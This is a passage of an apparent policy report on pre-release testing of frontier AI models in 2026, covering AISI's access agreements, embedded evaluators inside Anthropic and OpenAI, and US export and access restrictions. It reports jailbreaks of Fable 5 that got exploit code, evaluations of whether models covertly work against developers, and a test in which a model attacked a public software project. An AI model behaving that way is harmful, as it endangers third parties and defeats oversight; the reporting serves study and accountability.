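The third premise is right that developers can refuse access, but refusing has disadvantages for them. A company that refuses AISI access loses free expert testing and may appear to have something to hide, especially if its rivals cooperate. Chatham House suggests that countries negotiating together could use as leverage the companies' need for customers' trust and their interest in avoiding widespread disruption. These pressures make refusal less likely, but AISI still did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

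The home state also has reasons not to withhold access. The US government benefits when British testers find flaws in models that Americans use, and CAISI works with AISI, as in their joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. When Washington asked companies to withhold models from AISI in September, access returned after 17 days. But even an interruption that short can prevent testing before release. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, and the model went on sale within about a week after they ended, so a 17-day gap at the wrong time would have covered the whole period from the start of testing to release.

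### What past work keeps earning

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would be too broad. The premises are about knowledge of new models, but the conclusion covers all influence, including that of tests AISI has already done.

Developers can keep the repairs they have already made when an institute loses access. OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra withstands jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. If a company includes an institute's attacks in these checks, every later model has to withstand them, including models the institute never sees. Testing methods can also stay in use for years, as can a security team's habit of installing updates within hours.

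Some forms of this influence last longer than others. A repair may stop working when the developer redesigns the model or attackers find a way around it. A method lasts until it no longer suits newer models. Habits may last longer than either, because organisations have other reasons to keep them.

Other decisions need new findings every time. A developer deciding whether to launch a model needs findings about that model, and a government that wants to know how dangerous the most advanced models have become can't rely on one estimate for long. In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months, and three months later it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Old tests also become less useful. Once a model solves a cyber range every time, the range can still measure the speed and cost of later models, but not how much more they can do.

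## Voluntary access agreements

An institute that wants to study a closed model before release needs an agreement with the developer. British and American testers have worked under such agreements since 2023, first under a summit pledge and then under signed memoranda. Since the second half of 2026, private testing groups have also worked inside the companies under their own contracts.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 agreements

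Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, a group of governments met the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The British chair's summary recorded a plan for governments and companies to test the next generation of models together, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. No company signed the summary, and it did not specify which models the plan covered, when testers would get them or who would see the results.

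Some companies had already let outsiders test unreleased models. OpenAI says it began doing so with GPT-4, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations starting with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. Bletchley added governments to the outside testers.

In April 2024, months after the pledge, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the British institute test a model before release, though Google DeepMind had given it some access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to companies having to go through burdensome procedures in every country and said that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

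It is hard to say whether the three companies had broken their word, because the summary set no deadline for testing to begin. Two of them soon cooperated. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model that June. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the British and American institutes and several private groups. It also said that outside assessors had received early versions and final candidates of its o3 model.

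In August 2024, the American institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda record what both sides intend to do and usually aren't legally binding. NIST announced that the institute would get access to major new models from both companies before and after release, and would work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

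Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind in December. None is legally binding, and they cover much more than testing. The OpenAI memorandum, for example, provides for the company to share technical information with AISI, but it also deals with investment in data centres and the use of AI in public services.

In the United States, the distinction between voluntary and compulsory access became less clear in 2026. SpeechMap's critical commentary *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* reports that Anthropic announced pre-release government access to its future models around the time the June legal order ended. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving any foreign government access to a model.

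### What the agreements leave to discretion

The companies promise cooperation in general terms. The British memoranda describe shared aims and areas of work, but they do not entitle AISI to every new model, a minimum testing period or a particular level of access. A developer could give testers two days with a model that has all its safeguards on and still claim to have cooperated.

The institutes promise less, mainly feedback and discretion. AISI was at first so strict about confidentiality that its May 2024 results identified five models by colour instead of name, although all five were already on the market. It has since named the models in its most prominent evaluations, such as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra. Naming them makes the results far more useful to anyone choosing a particular model or defending against one.

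Private testers also have to guard companies' secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename even among themselves. These precautions make companies more willing to share, but they can also leave outsiders unaware that a test took place unless the tester or the company announces it.

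If a developer refuses access, the published agreements provide no penalty and no appeal. AISI can ask ministers to intervene, or wait and test the model as a customer, as it could with Mythos 5.1. Outside testing depends heavily on developers' consent, as METR's record shows. METR produced 12 of the 15 evaluation reports it lists in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could test without permission because the weights were open.

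### Why developers cooperate

Developers get expert testing without paying for it. Anthropic rebuilt parts of its defences after government testers broke through them, and it would otherwise have had to hire people of similar skill to get the same result. But AISI is no longer the only source of free help. METR also accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. The more of this work private groups and the company's own staff can do, the less a developer loses by turning a government institute away. Even free testing takes up engineers' time, and a serious finding may delay the launch.

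Outside testing can make a company's claims more believable. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators who have seen that information can tell the public whether the company's conclusions are reasonable. This benefit is greatest after an accident, when few people will take the company's word. It is smaller if customers don't care who tested the model, and a developer that expects a damaging report may prefer no report.

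Governments also hold secret information that companies cannot buy. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, on a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. A company working alone could not safely find out which details matter most, because the people who know are not allowed to discuss them. Intelligence agencies hold similar secrets about hostile hackers. But this gives an American developer more reason to work with CAISI than with AISI, because the US government holds most of the same kind of information. Britain's contribution is valuable mainly where British agencies know something that American ones do not.

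Finally, a company may cooperate in the hope of avoiding a law. This motive matters only while a law is possible but avoidable. British ministers have opposed mandatory testing, so a company that neglects AISI risks little for now. Once a government uses compulsion, cooperation has failed to prevent it. SpeechMap argues that this happened to Anthropic. Before the June order, the company was free to loosen its filters. By July a government agency had reviewed and approved the thresholds of its cyber filters, which SpeechMap calls "de facto regulation". A developer in that position has good reason to satisfy the US government first, so British requests may have to wait.

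All four reasons can weaken without anyone deciding to end cooperation. A company can keep its memorandum with Britain but send models later, answer fewer questions and give its best access to someone else.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In 2026, private groups began to get access as evaluators working inside AI companies, which no published government agreement mentions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that meaningful testing requires such evaluators, with access equivalent to an employee's. According to the paper, outsiders have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release, which is too late to catch incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a tester who sees only the model cannot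 check them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to such an arrangement in September 2026. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, under which outside evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

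EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was redacted. Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes these terms.

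METR's first large report from inside Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

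Readers cannot fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

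A right to redact anything non-public is much broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. The assessment had begun two months before the announcement, so its terms may have been different. The subject also made a difference, because competitors would like to know the pace of a company's research. By contrast, METR (2026) had reviewed an Anthropic report in March on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model and found only five redactions. It judged that publishing the missing passages would have done the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. As evaluators move from testing models to studying how companies build them, they will probably encounter more secrets that companies have a real commercial reason to keep.

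### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work with the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what each group will do. Much of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.

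| Evaluator | Subject | Scope or audience |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed during training | One very large training run, within which METR sets its own priorities |
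| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Six weeks, with a public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. From early December, Transluce staff are to use a handful of OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and a large number of records from earlier training and testing. If they want more, OpenAI decides whether they get it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI had to approve the staff in advance. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

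Transluce controls the text of its report, with two large exceptions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although studying such models is one reason to work inside the company. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

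If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the arrangement.

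That right is valuable because readers who know that a company blocked a line of inquiry can give the report less weight, and the company has to consider how the refusal will look. But it does not supply the missing evidence, and outsiders may not be able to tell a company that refuses for a good reason from one that is hiding a serious problem.

Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages. She argued that talking to employees matters because they can point out what an outsider has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation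 and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce itself does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Under the published terms, METR has more freedom at Anthropic than Transluce or Apollo Research has at OpenAI. METR's staff can speak more openly with Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic has committed to narrower grounds for redaction. The November report is a reason to wait and see how that commitment works in practice.

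### How firm the contracts are

The private agreements are more specific than the British memoranda. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI specifies how long access lasts and what Transluce's staff may examine. Transluce takes a disagreement first to its contact at OpenAI and then to executives or the board's safety committee, though it can also approach the committee directly. AISI has no comparable published route if a developer gives it a model late or withholds documents.

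Unlike the memoranda, a contract may also be enforceable in court, but this protection is probably weak in practice. An evaluator that sued a developer would be unlikely to get access to its next model, and a court case could last much longer than a six-week project. Transluce's terms also leave further access to OpenAI's discretion, so OpenAI could refuse it without breaching them. A contract also wouldn't normally require a company to defy a lawful government order.

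The contracts are short as well. OpenAI's obligations to Transluce cover one pilot, and the terms of the follow-up planned for 2027 are not final. The memoranda are vaguer, but they describe a lasting relationship between a company and a government that can offer it public contracts, planning decisions and political support. Letting a contract with a small nonprofit expire would draw less attention to OpenAI than abandoning a memorandum with Britain.

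### Is influence moving to private groups?

METR, a private evaluator, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, while AISI, a government institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Private evaluators can now study a model during training, when the company can still change how it builds the model. Their findings also reach the public. NPR reports that METR's November assessment led people in the field to call for new regulation of AI systems that help build more powerful ones.

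METR, Transluce and Goodfire may have another advantage because they are based in the United States. A US government request to keep models from foreign institutes would not necessarily affect them, so a developer could satisfy demands for independent scrutiny by working with these groups while Britain still lacked access.

Gyges disputes that METR is a meaningful check. He argues that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. He also points to METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to decline the audit. Anthropic later published terms that addressed part of his criticism by ruling out a veto, but they did not make METR larger or its access harder to withdraw.

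METR's funding is less of a worry because it relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It also told readers that Anthropic had removed key evidence, which a group eager to please the developer might have left out. But evaluators can become dependent on developers even without being paid by them, because they need to be invited back to keep their work and reputation. AISI has the same problem, although its salaries and next budget come from Parliament.

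Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing and verification is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI system might try to escape human control. Even an independent evaluator's verdict then rests largely on judgement, which others can't examine if the evidence is secret. This objection is strongest for the alignment questions that the private groups study and weaker for AISI's cyber ranges, where a model either takes over the network or does not.

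This difference in subject also limits how far private groups can replace an institute. OpenAI's four evaluators mainly study how its models behave during training and internal use, and whether the company would notice misbehaviour. Much of AISI's work is on what criminals or hostile states could do with a model. For that work it can draw on classified information and take urgent results straight to the NCSC, which has the standing to tell British organisations how to respond. METR can publish a warning, but no government department is in place to act on it.

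The two sides cooperate as well as compete. METR is working with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. It could pass on methods it develops inside the companies, and institutes could use them on models they can access themselves. Evidence is harder to share. Unless Anthropic agrees to disclose more, British officials see the same redacted version of METR's November report as everyone else.

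## The US export order of June 2026

Under the voluntary agreements, the developer decides whether a foreign institute may test its model. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government took that decision away from Anthropic. Ten days after promising a voluntary system, the government used export law to cut off every foreign user of the company's two newest models. It had never before applied export law to the use of an AI model over the internet.

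### The voluntary preview

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework for testing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to "other trusted partners". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that lobbying had cut this period from 90 days.

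Developers did not have to take part. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

The order gives allied governments' testers no role of their own. AISI could perhaps qualify as a trusted partner, but developers and the US government would choose those partners together, and the partners would get the model after American agencies had finished their preview. Even a purely voluntary system could therefore leave a foreign institute with less time to test before launch.

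The framework did not yet exist when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix software flaws.

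Anthropic said that the US government and AISI both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

### The letter of 12 June

The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, a major partner of Anthropic, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

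On the morning of Friday 12 June, the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director met to discuss it. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes officials who said they then could not reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said Amodei was on the phone with officials within 75 minutes of the first request.

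Anthropic received the letter, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 that afternoon. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main demand, that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model to any country or sharing it with a "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain the security concern in detail.

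Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner, which said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

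Some users kept access to Anthropic's models after the shutdown. The Pentagon and other US agencies were still using the most advanced ones, according to American officials and company executives cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Some Glasswing members also kept Mythos Preview, the older model that AISI had tested in April. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* names the security company Dragos as one of them.

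### Treating remote use as an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. The department can send one without publishing a rule or consulting anyone first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would have been involved in an ordinary licence application.

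Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

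Both provisions depend on something being exported. But when someone in London uses Fable 5, the model's parameters stay on computers run by or for Anthropic. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology behind it nor its source code. Cloud-computing companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when it sent the letter. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS did not already have that power.

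Treating a model as controlled technology was also new. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only a model's parameters. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter identified no such item.

On the military-intelligence ground, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

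The legal question matters to institutes because they do most of their testing of closed models remotely. Under the older reading, AISI could send requests to an American model without exporting anything, although sending the parameters to Britain might well need a licence. Under the letter's reading, even black-box testing is an export, and the Commerce Department can forbid it.

One customer, a start-up called Legion that makes AI tools for lawyers, had software developers in Canada who lost access to the models. It sued the department on 23 June, SC Media UK reports. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers under the statute. The department withdrew the order a week later, which gave the court a possible reason to end the case without deciding whether remote use is an export. Unless a court or Congress settles that question, the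 department can claim again that it is.

### How access came back

The government restored access in stages, and at each stage it treated the two models differently.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

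Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let organisations listed in an annex use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Chatham House noted that all the chosen organisations were American. British citizens who worked for them could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but those who tested models for AISI could not.

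On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. It did so at the government's request, without an export order.

Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as saying that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for them.

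Anthropic almost certainly did not introduce nationality checks in return for the withdrawal, although SC Media UK wrote that Fable 5 came back after the company introduced a "nationality-verification regime". The withdrawal removed the licence requirement for foreigners everywhere, so Anthropic no longer had a legal reason to check nationality, and its announcement offered Fable 5 to users globally without mentioning a check. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) had published a similar claim in June, along with a premature report that the model was back, but corrected the claim because it could find no evidence for it.

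Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out the three commitments in the 30 June letter. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

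According to Anthropic's announcement, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the US government, but not Britain, earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. These promises go further than the letter's three commitments, and it is unclear how many the government demanded.

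### What AISI lost

AISI almost certainly lost access to both models on 12 June. It is an agency of a foreign government, so the licence requirement applied to it directly, and Anthropic shut the models down worldwide within hours. Anthropic could have applied for a licence to keep AISI's access, but there is no public sign that it did. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, assumed that AISI was shut out. He complained in The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* that, while the ban lasted, AISI could not help Anthropic fix the flaws that worried the US government.

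The AI Security Institute did not mention the loss on its blog that month, and it is unclear when its testers resumed work. The order barred them for 18 days. They could use Fable 5 as ordinary customers from 1 July, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to return Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. AISI had Mythos 5 again by late July, when the model took part in the test that went wrong and led to an attack on a public software project. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), dates that test to 25 to 28 July. AISI therefore lacked privileged access to Mythos 5 for at least 18 days and at most about six weeks.

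It could still test other companies' models and Anthropic's older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Whether it kept access to Mythos Preview, as Dragos did, is unknown.

The interruption came just after AISI's testing had made a promising start. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a short period of testing. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave details the same day in a post that The Stack quotes. Within a few hours, he and a colleague got harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of a harmful task using digital tools. They had not yet found a universal jailbreak, and more time would probably have shown whether they could.

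While AISI was shut out, Anthropic trained the new classifier and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Both institutes had previously taken part in this kind of repair. Anthropic could carry it out without AISI, although AISI might have found weaknesses that CAISI missed.

### Whether AISI's finding led to the order

The evidence suggests that AISI did not help bring about its own exclusion, although Davies's post appeared three days before Lutnick's letter. Anthropic says the order followed the government's discovery of the Amazon report, and press accounts also name Amazon. Kessler would not confirm Jassy's reported warning when a member of Congress asked about it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models.

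CAISI works closely with AISI, and American officials could also read Davies's post themselves. His finding may have made them more likely to believe that Fable 5's safeguards were weak. But no official has cited it, and the bypass that Anthropic discussed with the government was Amazon's.

AISI's result appeared more serious than Amazon's. AISI was getting closer to a universal jailbreak, whereas Amazon's method, as Anthropic describes it, exposed only routine defensive work. If press accounts are right, Amazon's narrower finding had more effect because the head of a very large American company took it to senior officials. AISI had reported its finding to the developer and then to the public, as institutes normally do to get a flaw fixed.

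### Did Britain ask for an exemption?

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, reportedly tried to get British access restored. According to The Next Web, his office lobbied the White House over the weekend after the order, and a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of a British exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* gives the same account and adds that American officials thought any relaxation would more likely apply to all countries.

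Both reports take the "zero chance" remark from the Telegraph, which did not name its source, so they do not corroborate each other. It is therefore uncertain whether Britain made a formal request. The June exemption went only to American organisations, and when Lutnick lifted the order, he lifted it for everyone. Britain did not get access earlier than other countries, despite its close security ties with the United States and AISI's record of finding flaws in American models. The European Commission, which had gained access to the models only days before, lost it as well.

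Narayan told The Next Web that the central question for national security was Britain's own AI capability, and he did not dwell on AISI's access in public. A University of Surrey paper on the episode recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. AISI's memoranda with developers cannot bind the US government. A guarantee between governments would address that weakness, but it would still depend on Washington's willingness to honour it in an emergency.

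### The security case and the critics

The government's best argument rests on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 being the same model. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards prevented anyone with a Fable 5 account from using that ability, including a Chinese or Russian military intelligence officer using a false name. If officials had reason to think the safeguards were failing, they could suspend access at once and restore it later, but they could not undo a successful attack.

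Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique did not give users any of Mythos 5's special abilities. It tested eight other models on the one exploit Fable 5 had written, and all eight could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. If that is right, Amazon's method gave a foreign intelligence service nothing it could not get elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic also warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release anything, because no known safeguard stops all such jailbreaks.

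Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and ran these comparisons itself, but the government's later conduct fits the company's account. Commerce withdrew the order once Anthropic had blocked this technique and made its promises, although universal jailbreaks remained possible. By Anthropic's account, CAISI considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's suggestion that the department's experts had judged the risk high, unless they changed their minds or their superiors weighed the evidence differently.

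A better defence of the order than the one based on Amazon's report is that officials may have feared what the next jailbreak would expose. AISI had just made quick progress, which gave that fear some support. But a government with this fear would want skilled testers to keep looking for jailbreaks, and the order shut AISI out.

Other critics objected to the use of export controls. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Irish Times that they were "very poorly suited" to the purpose because they kept the models from foreign governments just when allies were supposed to use them for cyber defence. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argued that the order undermined the administration's plan to persuade other countries to build on American AI. In Congress, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Representative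 Liccardo's office, called the order a significant new use of export powers. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, pointed out that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had negotiated the settlement out of public view.

Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. He did not promise that the department would act differently next time. Spencer Fane concluded that the threat of such orders makes the voluntary framework coercive in practice. A developer that wants to avoid another shutdown also has reason to hesitate before giving a foreign institute access that Washington might dislike. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* recounts that Anthropic launched the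 model on 1 September without giving it to AISI for testing beforehand. The export order had ended two months earlier.

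## The US request to hold models back from Britain, September 2026

AISI got no chance to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched it on 1 September 2026, even though no export order applied to the model and the company had a signed memorandum with Britain. ITPro described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release, which is true at least since regular testing began in 2024. Three weeks later AISI also missed out on testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the press learned that the White House had asked both companies to delay Britain's access.

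### How access stopped

Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, and only approved members of Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" in an announcement quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It said it was working with the US government to add more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. AISI could not sign up as an ordinary customer because Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale.

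On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met Prime Minister Burnham at the United Nations the same day. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering the models launched two days earlier.

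Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. There is little doubt that the White House made the request, but neither government has published its text or date.

The American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. Asked to justify this, the official told Politico, "Because they're American companies", and added that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

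That reasoning fits Mythos 5.1 better than the later models. American agencies could use early access to a powerful model with light safeguards to find and fix flaws in their own systems. But Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models had already launched when Politico published its story. Once customers can use a model, keeping it from AISI protects American systems only if AISI would have received a version with weaker safeguards and then leaked it or lost control of it during a test.

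The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position. According to Reuters' summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the newspaper reports of the request and of its reversal. The interruption lasted about 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

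### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI

US policy is the most likely explanation, and the official's remark to Politico is the most direct evidence for it. There is also some evidence that the US government was choosing who could use such models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the government had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

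Around the end of August, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, the Cabinet Office told ITPro. This seems to contradict a policy covering every frontier model, but it may only mean that the Americans had tested Astra first. The official had described a policy of reviewing models before allies did, which would let AISI test them afterwards, and *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), a commentary, lists the US government among Astra's first testers. The White House may also have become stricter in September.

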